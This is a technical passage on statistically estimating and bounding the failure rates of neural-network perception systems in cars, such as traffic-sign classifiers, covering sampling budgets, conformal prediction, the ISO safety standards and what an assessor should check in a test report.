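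A sharp step breaks CLEVER's requirement that the slope be limited, so Goodfellow also considers steps with very narrow ramps, which meet the requirement but which a finite sample will almost always miss. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds that CLEVER avoids the flat slopes caused by saturated probabilities because it uses raw scores, and is likely to escape a small flat area because it samples many points. It acknowledges that rounding layers need separate treatment. Goodfellow notes that removing such a layer before the calculation may help, but a tester must first know about the problem, and CLEVER does not detect it.

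If the fitted distribution is wrong, the method gives no valid lower bound on the distance to the nearest failing image. Such a bound requires an upper limit on the steepest slope, but the largest sampled slope is only a lower limit. A tester should at least compare the score with the distance to the nearest failing image found by an attack, since a score above that distance is too high.

### Conformal output sets

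Conformal prediction adds a margin to a network's output so that the resulting set usually contains the right answer. Suppose a network draws boxes around pedestrians. For each of 999 labelled pedestrians not used in training, the tester measures how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole person. If the 950th smallest of these numbers is 12 pixels and the car expands every new box by 12 pixels on each side, the expanded boxes will contain the whole pedestrian at least 95% of the time on average.

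The argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 999 calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 95% chance of having one of the 950 smallest errors. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

The 95% is an average over both calibration samples and new pedestrians. About one calibration sample in 20 gives a margin whose true coverage is below 93.8%. To be 95% confident that this particular margin covers at least 95% of pedestrians, the tester should again use an order-statistic bound, which here means taking the 961st smallest number instead of the 950th.

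Either way, the coverage is an average over the pedestrians the car meets, not a guarantee for each one. If 90% of them appear by day and the widened boxes contain 99% of those, an overall coverage of 95% means that the boxes contain only 59% of those who appear at night. Calibrating day and night separately fixes this gap, but it requires enough labelled night images and doesn't help with groups that the tester hasn't identified.

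If the calibration cases don't represent conditions on the road, the 95% coverage guarantee no longer holds, although a weaker one may. Suppose 3% of the pedestrians encountered in use appear in snow, which the calibration images never included, and the rest match those images. Average coverage is then still at least about 92%, even if every box in snow misses its pedestrian, but conformal prediction guarantees no coverage for the pedestrians in snow.

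## From one input to many

A network that almost never misreads perturbed copies of one photograph of a 50 km/h sign may misread every perturbed copy of another. A claim about a car in use has to cover images nobody has taken yet, so the tester has to sample photographs as well as perturbations.

### The average and the share above a limit

Write p(x) for the violation probability in the input region around image x, and let X be an image drawn at random from those the network meets in use. The average violation probability is

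$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}[\,p(X)\,],$$

which is the chance that a random image with a random perturbation fails. The tester may instead want the share of images whose own violation probability exceeds a limit ℓ:

$$\pi = \Pr\big(p(X) > \ell\big).$$

Suppose network A fails on 0.1% of the noisy copies of every sign, while network B fails on every copy of one sign in a thousand and never on the others. Both have an average failure rate of 0.1%, so they misread equally many frames in the long run. A car that compares successive frames can correct A's errors by majority vote if the noise is independent between frames, but it can't correct B's this way, because B misreads the same sign in every frame. The share of signs with a failure rate above 1% is zero for A and 0.1% for B.

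The average therefore suits claims about the total number of failures, and it is the quantity engineers convert into an hourly failure rate. The share suits claims that depend on how failures are spread, such as the claim that several looks at the same sign are enough. A claim about specific images, such as every sign on a fixed shuttle route, requires testing each one.

Mu and Lim prefer the average violation probability p̄ to the share π of images whose violation probability exceeds a limit ℓ, because someone has to justify the limit and a high limit makes a network look better. If 99% of images have a violation probability below 10%, the average can still be as high as 10.9%. Conversely, Markov's inequality gives π ≤ p̄/ℓ, so an average of 0.1% allows up to 10% of images to have a violation probability above 1%.

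Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) introduced the average as the "total statistical robustness metric" in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. They count wrong answers, but Zhao uses nearly the same name for the average probability that the answer stays unchanged, so readers have to check which definition a report uses. Only two of the methods in Zhao's table estimate this average, and most of the others concern a single input.

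Wang and colleagues also examined how accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied from image to image. A network trained on noisy images classified 92.4% of randomly perturbed test images correctly, and one trained on attacked images classified 88.1% correctly. For more than 80% of the images, each network was right under practically every perturbation. On the rest, the attack-trained network was right under nearly all perturbations of a given image or wrong under nearly all of them, while the noise-trained network was often right under some and wrong under others.

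### A budget for 1,000 photographs

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 photographs at random from those the network meets in use, and wants to show that p(x) is at most 10⁻³ at every one. An ordinary zero-failure test at 95% confidence takes 2,995 perturbations per photograph. But if every p(x) were just above the limit, about 50 of the 1,000 photographs would pass by luck. For 95% joint confidence, meaning that all 1,000 bounds hold together in 95% of repetitions, the tester divides δ by 1,000:

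$$N = \frac{\ln(0.05/1000)}{\ln(1-0.001)} \approx 9{,}900.$$

That makes 9.9 million runs in all, or about 2¾ hours at 1,000 images per second.

The result so far covers only these photographs. If all of them pass, the tester can apply the zero-failure rule again, this time counting photographs instead of perturbations. With 95% confidence, the share of images in use that lie above the limit is at most

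$$1-0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

In the worst case, those images fail every time and all the others fail at the limit of 0.1%. The average failure rate is then at most 0.003 × 1 + 0.997 × 0.001, or about 0.4%. Each of the two steps has a 5% chance of error, so the overall confidence is 90%.

Testing more perturbations per photograph barely lowers the bound on the average failure rate. Lowering the limit for each photograph to 10⁻⁶ takes 9.9 billion runs, or 115 days, and reduces the bound on the average only from 0.4% to 0.3%. The remaining 0.3% is due to the number of photographs and would fall to 0.03% with 10,000 of them.

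A tester who only wants to bound π, the share of images above the limit, doesn't need joint confidence. An image above the limit passes all 2,995 draws at most 5% of the time, so all 1,000 photographs pass with probability at most (1 − 0.95π)^1000. This bound equals 5% when π ≈ 0.32%. About 3 million runs therefore support almost the same bound on the share, with 95% confidence overall.

The joint test is also very hard to pass. A network with p(x) = 10⁻⁵ everywhere, a hundred times better than required, would produce about 99 failures in 9.9 million runs. If the test allowed up to five failures per photograph, it would need about 20,500 perturbations of each photograph, and this network would almost certainly pass.

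### One perturbation per fresh photograph

To bound the average failure probability p̄, the tester can draw a new photograph for every run and perturb it once. Each run then fails with probability p̄, independently of the others, so the binomial bound applies. A thousand runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that p̄ is at most 0.3%. This bound is tighter than the 0.4% from 9.9 million runs, and the tester could have obtained it from the first perturbation of each photograph alone.

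With n photographs and m perturbations of each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(p(X)\big)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p(X)(1-p(X))\big]}{nm}.$$

Extra perturbations reduce only the second term. Suppose 10% of photographs have a violation probability of 10% and the rest never fail, so the average is 1%:

| Photographs | Perturbations of each | Runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
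|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.10 |

For a given number of runs, new photographs are never worse than repeated perturbations of the same ones, and are usually better. But a labelled photograph can cost far more than a run, so a tester who has only 1,000 photographs and wants an estimate should still perturb each one several times.

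Wang and colleagues found that one perturbation per image is "often sufficiently accurate in practice" for both evaluating and training a network. They argue that a few fragile images dominate the average, so poor estimates for the robust ones have little effect, and that errors on different images tend to cancel out. In training, five perturbations per image performed about as well as one but took longer. They don't give figures for the comparison, but the variance formula supports their conclusion for large sets of images.

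Their theorem on how well results carry over from a sample to new images points the same way. It contains a sampling error term for a loss between 0 and 1,

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

that depends on the number of images n but not on the number of perturbations. The proof treats all perturbations of one image as a block. Results within a block depend on each other, while the blocks are independent.

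When only 100 images are available, Wang and colleagues recommend estimating p(x) more precisely at each one. They tried a method that applies more perturbations to the images whose results vary most. It produced somewhat steadier estimates for the same number of runs, but had no noticeable advantage on larger sets.

### Bounding the average through the share

Mu and Lim call 1 − p̄ "tower robustness", after the tower law, which says that averaging within each region and then across regions gives the overall average. They bound it indirectly. If s is the share of images that pass their binomial test for the limit ℓ, with error probability α, the lower bound is

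$$1-\bar p \;\ge\; (1-\ell)\,\frac{s-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The factor 1 − ℓ allows for failures at images below the limit, and subtracting α allows for images that passed by luck. With the default of 10% for both ℓ and α, even a network that passes on every image gets a bound of 73.6%. The bound is this low partly because of a sign error in the derivation. The denominator should be 1 − α, which would raise the bound to 90%, so the printed bound is still valid but looser than necessary.

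The experiments covered networks from six training methods, using 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. With smaller settings of ℓ and α, the best lower bound on CIFAR-10 was just over 90.6%, for a network trained with CVaR, a method that concentrates on the worst of the random perturbations. Training on attacked images gave a bound of slightly more than 80%.

The formula uses the observed s as if it were the true share. With 10,000 images the sampling error is small, but if 95 of 100 images pass, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true share is only about 90%. A tester should use that lower bound in the formula instead of s and add the bound's δ to the total chance of error.

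Perturbing each image once is usually simpler and gives a tighter bound. Suppose 5% of images always fail and the rest never do. With ℓ and α both at 1%, the printed formula gives a lower bound of 92.1% and requires at least 459 runs for every image that passes. One run on each of 10,000 images gives a lower bound of about 94.6% with 95% confidence. The indirect method is more useful when a verification tool has already proved some images free of failures, because those images count as passes without any sampling.

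### Sampling images and searching around each one

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, sample images and check the worst case around each one. They use a local robustness check, which they call an oracle, to look for the distance to the nearest image that gets a different answer. They record this distance and the probability that the network assigns to its answer for the sampled image. An image is a counterexample to a pair (ρ, κ) if this probability is at least κ but the distance is less than ρ.

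The zero-failure rule would be enough for one pair chosen in advance. If none of about 53,000 sampled images is a counterexample, then with 99.5% confidence, fewer than one image in 10,000 is. But the tester wants to choose the largest ρ for each κ after seeing the results, which requires a guarantee that holds for all pairs at once.

An ε-net provides it. For a given family of sets, an ε-net is a sample that contains at least one point from every set with probability ε or more. Here each pair (ρ, κ) defines one set, which consists of its counterexamples. If the sample is an ε-net and contains no counterexample to a pair, the probability of drawing one is below ε, whenever the tester chose the pair. A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ′ if

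$$s \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon\ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta'} + 2\ln(2s) - \ln\big(1-e^{-s\varepsilon/8}\big)\Big).$$

The 2 before ln(2s) is the VC dimension of the family, a measure of how many ways its sets can divide up a sample. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ′ = 0.005, it gives 989,534 images, about 19 times as many as for a single pair. A tester who fixes a grid of 10,000 pairs in advance could instead divide δ′ among them and would need about 145,000 images.

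The final guarantee applies to images whose answer has a probability of at least κ. Among these, the share with a failing image closer than ρ is below ε/p_min, where p_min is the smallest share of all images that such a group may make up. Blohm and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁴ and p_min to 0.01, which gives a bound of 1% with 99% confidence overall.

The experiments consisted of 230 runs on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. Runs that checked images with PGD, a gradient attack, used 989,534 images each. Runs with auto_LiRPA, which computes provable bounds, used 31,635 images and allowed a conditional bound of 5% because the method is slower. The longest runs took about five hours on average with PGD and four with auto_LiRPA.

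Blohm and colleagues then compared the results with 10,000 separate test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs and inconsistent with it in the other 19. Those 19 are 8% of the runs, above the permitted error of 1%, although chance in the test set could account for some of them. They trace many of the 19 to particular splits of the data.

With PGD, the certificate covers only failures that this attack can find, because a stronger attack might find a closer failing image. The auto_LiRPA distances are conservative, meaning that they may underestimate the distance to the nearest failing image.

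A more serious problem is that the sampled images are noisy copies of held-out photographs, about 99 of each for CIFAR-10, so the guarantee covers noisy versions of those 10,000 photographs, not new photographs. With 10,000 independent images, the formula gives an ε of about 0.7%, and dividing by p_min turns this into a useless bound of 72%.

Blohm and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and prove a weaker bound for it, (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). Here Λ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. With their PGD settings, a Λ of 0.5% pushes the bound above 100%. Noisy copies of old photographs hardly overlap with new photographs, so the true Λ is probably close to 1. So the evidence that their results carry over to new photographs comes from the comparison with the test images, not from the theorem.

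### Selected, repeated and consecutive images

Many studies perturb only photographs that the network already classifies correctly. In *PRBench*, the ordinarily trained network had an average violation probability of about 2.4% on such photographs, but it also misclassified 5.15% of the clean test set. If the misclassified photographs stay misclassified under noise, the average over the whole test set is about 7.4%.

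Removing dark or blurred photographs has a similar effect. If such images make up 2% of those the system receives in use, the true average can be up to 2 percentage points above the bound. Adding more night images is harmless if the tester bounds the failure probability separately for day and night, then weights each bound by how often those conditions occur in use. These weights come from the operational profile, Zhao's term for the distribution of inputs the system receives in operation, and are usually estimates themselves.

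Near-duplicates make a sample look larger than it is. If 1,000 photographs show 100 physical signs ten times each, and the network tends to get all ten photographs of a sign right or all ten wrong, the tester has only about 100 independent results. If the network makes no errors, the upper bound on the share of inputs that fail is 3% instead of 0.3%.

The problem is worse with video because many frames show the same sign. At 30 frames per second, a sign that stays in view for three seconds fills 90 frames, so 1,000 consecutive frames may show only 11 signs. Treating each sign as one block, as in the proof by Wang and colleagues, gives a bound of 24%. This still assumes the 11 signs are independent, but signs on one drive share weather, light and camera. The tester should take one random frame per sign, from many separate drives. The result is then an average over signs instead of frames,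 which is often closer to what a safety claim is about.

The split between training and test images needs the same care. If neighbouring frames of one recording end up in both sets, the network is tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on, and a low failure count is weak evidence of how it will perform on new roads.

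## What automotive failure rates demand of the estimate

A tester who has an upper bound on the average violation probability still needs a limit to compare it with. The strictest failure rate in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 11,400 years of continuous operation. The standard sets this rate for hardware that breaks, so it does not directly apply to a network that reads signs.

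### A limit for broken hardware

ISO 26262 sorts safety goals into four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Part 5, on hardware, gives two methods for showing that random hardware failures are sufficiently unlikely to violate a safety goal (ISO, 2018). The first combines the failure rates of the parts into a single rate for the whole system, and the second examines each possible fault separately. A carmaker that chooses the second method doesn't have to calculate a combined rate. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, lists the limits for the combined rate as 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures per hour) for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

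Engineers can measure how often a type of chip breaks, but software doesn't wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that software failures are systematic, meaning that only a design change can remove their cause. It considers measuring software safety through random failures infeasible, and unhelpful for finding design faults. Part 5 of ISO 26262 also excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken, so it doesn't cover a network that runs exactly as built on working hardware but reads a speed limit of 50 as 80.

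A systematic failure can still have a probability. The network gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives a particular image, but that image turns up on the road at random. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that engineers design machine-learning components knowing they have an error rate. An hourly failure rate therefore makes sense for a network, but the hardware limit was not meant to apply to networks.

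### Limits that the carmaker has to set

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers errors of this kind. It addresses hazards that arise when a system works as built but not well enough, and lists poor robustness to variations in sensor input as one cause. It excludes cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, explains that both standards are necessary because a system can comply with ISO 26262 and still lack robustness within its operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather and traffic conditions in which it is meant to work.

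ISO 21448 sets no universal failure rate. The carmaker specifies an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and then evaluates the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. According to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), companies rely heavily on fatality databases and recordings of ordinary driving to choose the criterion. They then derive a validation target, the number of test hours or representative miles needed to show that the system meets the criterion. If the criterion allows one dangerous false braking per million hours, for example, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets it takes about 3 million hours of testing without any such event. The standard's predecessor, ISO (2019), included an example of how to set an acceptable false alarm rate for emergency braking, but only in an annex.

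Experts have found ISO 21448 unclear on quantitative validation. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, asked how the standard "requires or suggests" such validation, and aimed to adjust its risk terms and suggest improvements. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) argues that machine learning needs quantitative requirements as well as the qualitative methods in ISO 26262.

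ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers AI components, including wrong outputs from a trained model. It has one section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and another on metrics and thresholds. The second is in the clause on deriving safety requirements, so the carmaker chooses a limit for a network as part of its own analysis. It can use the figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour as a benchmark, but has to justify doing so.

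### A draft standard without a confidence level

ISO/IEC 24029-3 is a draft standard on statistical robustness tests for neural networks in any industry. The December 2025 version cites the splitting method of Webb and colleagues and the last-particle test of Tit and colleagues (ISO/IEC, 2025). The tester sets a critical probability before the assessment, and the network passes if its violation probability is below that value.

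The draft requires no confidence level or sample size, and it accepts an estimate of the failure probability rather than an upper bound. If the critical probability is 0.1% and a tester sees no failures in ten images, the estimate is zero and, on a literal reading, the network passes. A network that fails on 5% of images would pass this test 60% of the time. The test by Tit and colleagues, which the draft cites, does limit the chance of a wrong pass if its sampling assumptions hold. A carmaker can close the gap in the draft by writing a confidence level into the test plan.

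The draft also describes statistical methods as "not sound", meaning that they can report a property as proved when it is false. A test with 95% confidence is not sound, even if its confidence level is exactly right, because it accepts some bad networks. Part 2 of the same series (ISO/IEC, 2023) similarly distinguishes demonstrating robustness, which statistics can do, from proving it, which takes formal analysis. But the 2025 draft overstates what statistical methods can do when it adds that they can explore the entire input space, because even 3 × 10¹³ draws cover a negligible part of a region with 10^7198 images.

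Some of the draft's other requirements would improve many published tests. The tester must assess meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as each one separately, and must regularly collect representative data once the network is in use. These requirements may still change. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record, and the ISO/IEC catalogue lists it as under development.

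### From an hourly rate to a single frame

Suppose a carmaker does adopt 10⁻⁸ per hour as its limit for harmful misreadings. A camera at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If every failing frame were a hazard, the limit per frame would be

$$p \le \frac{10^{-8}}{3600 \times 30} \approx 9.3 \times 10^{-14}.$$

The zero-failure rule requires about 3.2 × 10¹³ samples to show this with 95% confidence. One processor that handles 10,000 images per second would need just over 100 years, and a thousand processors would need just over five weeks. At $2 per processor-hour, the test would cost about $1.8 million, which a large carmaker can afford. To have a 90% chance of passing, the network would need a true p of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

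A test this large can go wrong in ways that don't matter in smaller ones. If the program starts each image from its own 32-bit random seed, for instance, there are only 4.3 billion seeds, so each image would appear about 7,500 times. The test would then support a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Using recorded video would not reduce the driving required, because 3.2 × 10¹³ frames at 30 per second amount to 300 million hours of driving, as many as a zero-failure test of the hourly rate itself. The five-week test is possible only because a computer generates the images, and its result applies only to the distribution from which the computer draws them.

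### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Let Q be the distribution that the tester samples from, P the distribution on the road, and F the set of failing images. The probabilities that P and Q assign to F can differ by at most d, the total variation distance that Blohm and colleagues used to compare noisy copies with new photographs. Therefore,

$$P(F) \;\le\; Q(F) + d.$$

If the sampled test gives an upper bound U on Q(F), then U + d is an upper bound on the failure probability on the road, with the same confidence level as long as d is known. More samples reduce U but don't change d.

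The real failure probability can come very close to this limit. Suppose a share d of real frames show low sun through a cracked windscreen, the assumed distribution Q never produces such a frame, and the network misreads all of them. Sampling from Q would never reveal these failures. To guarantee a failure probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame in this way, d itself has to be below that figure, which allows at most one such frame in 11,400 years of driving.

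No realistic amount of data can establish this. A thousand hours of recordings contain 108 million frames. If none of them shows the cracked windscreen, the 95% upper bound on its share of frames is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 300,000 times too high. This calculation also assumes that the frames are independent, and it covers only one kind of image, which someone had to anticipate.

A tester can show that d is large much more easily, by training a second network to tell real images from generated ones. On an equal mix of the two, no classifier can be right more than (1 + d)/2 of the time. If the second network is right 75% of the time, d is at least 50%, and the bound U + d is too large to be useful.

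However, the bound is often far too pessimistic. In the earlier example of a flat boundary at 6.36σ, a σ 5% larger than assumed raised p only from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yet the total variation distance between the two noise distributions over all 3,072 pixel values is about 94%, because the total strength of the noise in an image nearly always reveals which distribution it came from. The network's answer depends only on the noise in one direction, where the distance is 2.4%. So a large d doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong, and a detectable difference between real and simulated images may have no effect on the failure rate.

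A ratio gives a more useful limit for small probabilities. If no image is more than c times as likely on the road as in the test, then P(F) ≤ c·Q(F). With c = 10, the tester can compensate with ten times as many samples. But the condition fails for any image that can occur on the road but not in the test. It also fails if the tester has underestimated the σ of Gaussian noise, because the ratio then grows without limit as the noise gets stronger. The tester has to add the real probability of all images that exceed the ratio, and that probability again has to be below 10⁻¹³. More test samples can't show that it is, because this requires knowledge of how often rare conditions occur on the road.

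### Runs of failing frames

The limit of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ assumes that a single failing frame is a hazard. Most systems pass the readings through a tracker, a program that combines successive frames. Suppose the tracker accepts a wrong speed limit only after three failing frames in a row. Let r be the probability that the frame after a failing one also fails. Runs of failures begin at a rate of p(1 − r) per frame, and if r stays the same throughout a run, a share r² of them last at least three frames. The hourly rate of false readings is then

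$$108{,}000 \; p\,(1-r)\,r^2.$$

For a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, this gives:

| Chance that the next frame also fails | Permitted p | Samples for a 95% test | Time at 10,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for any frame (independent) | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 66,000 | 7 seconds |
| 1% | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 billion | 3.7 days |
| 50% | 7.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.0 trillion | 13 years |
| 90% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 trillion | 8 years |

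If frames fail independently, the tracker relaxes the limit on p by a factor of almost 500 million. The factor drops to 8 if a failed frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another. At 90%, the limit is slightly looser than at 50% because the same number of failing frames forms fewer, longer runs.

A tester learns little about r by sampling noisy versions of one photograph, because electronic noise changes from frame to frame, while dirt on a sign or low sun affects every frame in which the sign appears. The tester can estimate r from real video by examining what follows each failing frame, but a network that meets the limit will produce almost no failing frames.

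Other parts of the system can tighten the limit. A tracker that accepts a wrong reading may keep it until the next sign, so a tenth of a second of failing frames can lead to kilometres of driving at the wrong speed. Several functions may also have to share the permitted rate. An example in the hardware part of ISO 26262 divides one limit between two systems. If ten functions share 10⁻⁸ per hour equally, each gets 10⁻⁹ per hour, and each test needs ten times as many samples.

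### A second opinion from the map

For sign reading, the carmaker can also set the limit per sign instead of per frame. Zhao recommends first choosing such a measure for the whole system, then working out what it requires of the network, given the architecture and how failures depend on each other.

Suppose a car passes 20 speed limit signs an hour and checks each reading against a map. If the map misses one misreading in a thousand, the network can be allowed to misread at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the signs, and a zero-failure test needs 6 million signs. But misreadings and map errors probably share causes. At roadworks, temporary signs are often dirty or crooked, and the map still shows the old limit. If the map instead misses one misreading in a hundred, the test needs 60 million signs.

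These would have to be different signs, not noisy copies of a few. The figure for the map is also an uncertain estimate. If the tester multiplies a 95% upper bound for the network by a 95% upper bound for the map, the product is a valid bound with only 90% confidence. Zhao considers it harder to carry such uncertainties through to the claim about the whole system than to obtain them for the network.

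### Hundreds of millions of miles

Conventional software raises the same difficulty. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour because it would take far too long. For 10⁻⁸ per hour, a zero-failure test takes 300 million hours, which is 34,000 years for one car or more than three years for 10,000 cars driving day and night. They also rejected the usual workaround of running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities, because showing that the programs fail independently at such low rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure probabilities of the camera and the map.

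Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics. Suppose that every failure rate λ seems equally plausible at first. After t hours without a failure, the density of λ is te^(−λt), and the probability of another t hours without one is

$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac12 .$$

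A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify an even bet on the next thousand, but hardly any confidence about the next 100 million.

*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to autonomous vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the autonomous cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

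At that speed, the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 27 times the ASIL D limit for hardware. The two figures count different events, since a hardware failure that violates a safety goal may not kill anyone. But the comparison shows how strict the hardware limit would be if a carmaker applied it to every misread frame.

### Evidence from before the test

These calculations use only the test results as evidence. An assessor usually has other evidence too, such as design reviews, verification results and simulated drives. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in 2011, combines such evidence with a record of failure-free operation without requiring a complete prior distribution.

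The assessor makes only a partial statement, such as "the probability that the failure rate is at most ε is at least θ". Many priors fit this statement. The method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer to the question of whether the rate is below the required limit b, where b is higher than ε. That prior places a probability of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the car meets the limit is then at least

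$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-bn}} .$$

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this approach to road tests of autonomous vehicles in 2019. With Kalra and Paddock's figure as the limit b, and ε ten times lower, reaching a probability of 95% takes the following distances:

| Prior probability θ that the car is ten times better than the limit | Miles without a death |
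|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who starts with a prior probability of 90% needs just over a quarter of the 275 million miles. One who starts with 50% needs slightly more than 275 million, partly because the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with that 50%, and partly because its 95% is the probability that the car meets the limit rather than a confidence level.

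The method helps only if the assessor has reason to believe the car is better than required. If ε equals b, the worst prior puts the good and bad rates right next to each other, and no amount of driving can distinguish them, so the probability stays at θ. For a required rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, with θ = 90% and ε again ten times lower, the test still takes 83 million hours, or almost a year for 10,000 cars driving day and night.

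A single failure changes the calculation because the partial statement allows a prior that places all of θ on a failure rate of zero. One failure rules out that rate, and with it all of the assessor's favourable evidence. To continue, the assessor must also state the lowest believable failure rate. This is reasonable for a neural network, since nobody expects it to be perfect.

A sampled bound on the violation probability can help support θ, but it can't justify a θ higher than the assessor's confidence in the perturbation distribution. If an engineer sees a 10% chance that the test distribution left out an important kind of image, they can safely claim a θ of at most 90%, whether the test used a million images or 3.2 × 10¹³.

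## Checking an estimate and placing it in a safety argument

An assessor can recalculate a binomial bound in seconds. The assessor needs longer to find out what the tester sampled and whether the tested network is the one in the car, and can do so only if the tester recorded these details.

### What belongs in the test report

With entries like these, an assessor could interpret a test of the traffic-sign classifier and repeat it:

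| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Network version | Build 14, with a checksum of the file |
| Numerical format | 8-bit parameters, run on the car's own processor |
| Input region | One photograph of a 50 km/h sign, each pixel value changed by at most 5 |
| Perturbation distribution | Gaussian, standard deviation 2 grey levels, rounded to whole numbers and cut off at ±5 |
| Reason for the distribution | Fitted to 500 exposures from this camera model, checked against 500 others |
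| Failure criterion | Any answer other than "50" |
| Method | Zero-failure test for p ≤ 0.1% |
| Draws N and failures k | N = 4,603, k = 0 |
| Stopping rule | N fixed in a test plan dated before the first draw |
| Confidence level | 99% |
| Random numbers | Name of the generator, and the seed |
| Every test run | Build 12: 3 failures. Build 13: 1 failure. Build 14: none |

The last row affects the confidence level because three tests at 99% confidence together have up to a 3% chance of passing a network with p above 0.1%. The assessor should therefore treat the result for build 14 as having 97% confidence.

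ISO/IEC's draft standard on statistical tests, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), would require some of these entries, though not N or the confidence level. Testers would have to document the tools and algorithms that produced the test data and justify any division of the data into regions.

### Faults and their symptoms

A limit chosen after the test tends to fit the result closely. One failure in 2,996 draws gives a 95% bound of 0.16%, so if the permitted p in the report is 0.2%, the assessor should ask where it came from. The ISO/IEC draft leaves room for this fault because, if nobody sets a threshold at the start, developers set one later in light of a "baseline performance evaluation", which could be an earlier test of the same network. Tracing the limit to a vehicle requirement that is older than the test avoids the problem. If there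 is no such requirement, the tester can still report the bound as a measurement, but not as a pass. Awadid and Robert mention another option, measuring the network at every intensity down to zero, whatever the threshold, so that the reader sees the whole curve instead of only the point where the network passed.

Retraining until the test passes is harder to spot, because the final test may look perfect. A high build number with only one reported test is a warning sign. If ten successive builds all have a p just above 0.1%, and each gets a fresh zero-failure test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The tester can plan for ten attempts by using 5,296 draws per test instead of 2,995, which keeps that chance to at most 5%. If the engineers retrained on the test images themselves, the result is worthless, and the assessor can check for this by running the network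 on images from a new seed.

Engineers often quantise a network after training, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. This produces a different network. If quantisation changes the answer on one noisy copy in 500, p can rise from almost zero to 0.2%. A checksum that doesn't match the file in the car, or a test log that lists a graphics server, is a sign that the test wasn't run on the deployed network. ISO/IEC recommends a statistical check after any change of arithmetic, including a change in the order of calculations, which can alter how a computer rounds a sum. For a limit of 0.1%, the simplest check is to repeat the whole test on the deployed file.

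Repeated seeds produce repeated images, which a tester can find by counting the distinct images. Deliberate tampering is much harder to detect. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with the random number generator used in randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input. The resulting certificates overstated or understated robustness by a factor of up to 81. The randomness tests that NIST, the American standards institute, suggests did not detect the change.

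The flat-boundary example shows how small such a change can be. Suppose a faulty generator makes the noise 10% weaker in the one direction that leads to failure and leaves the other 3,071 directions unchanged. The boundary is then effectively 5.6σ away instead of 5σ, and p appears about 20 times smaller than it is. Testing individual pixel values would not reveal this. The assessor should therefore repeat the run with a different generator and a seed that the tester did not choose.

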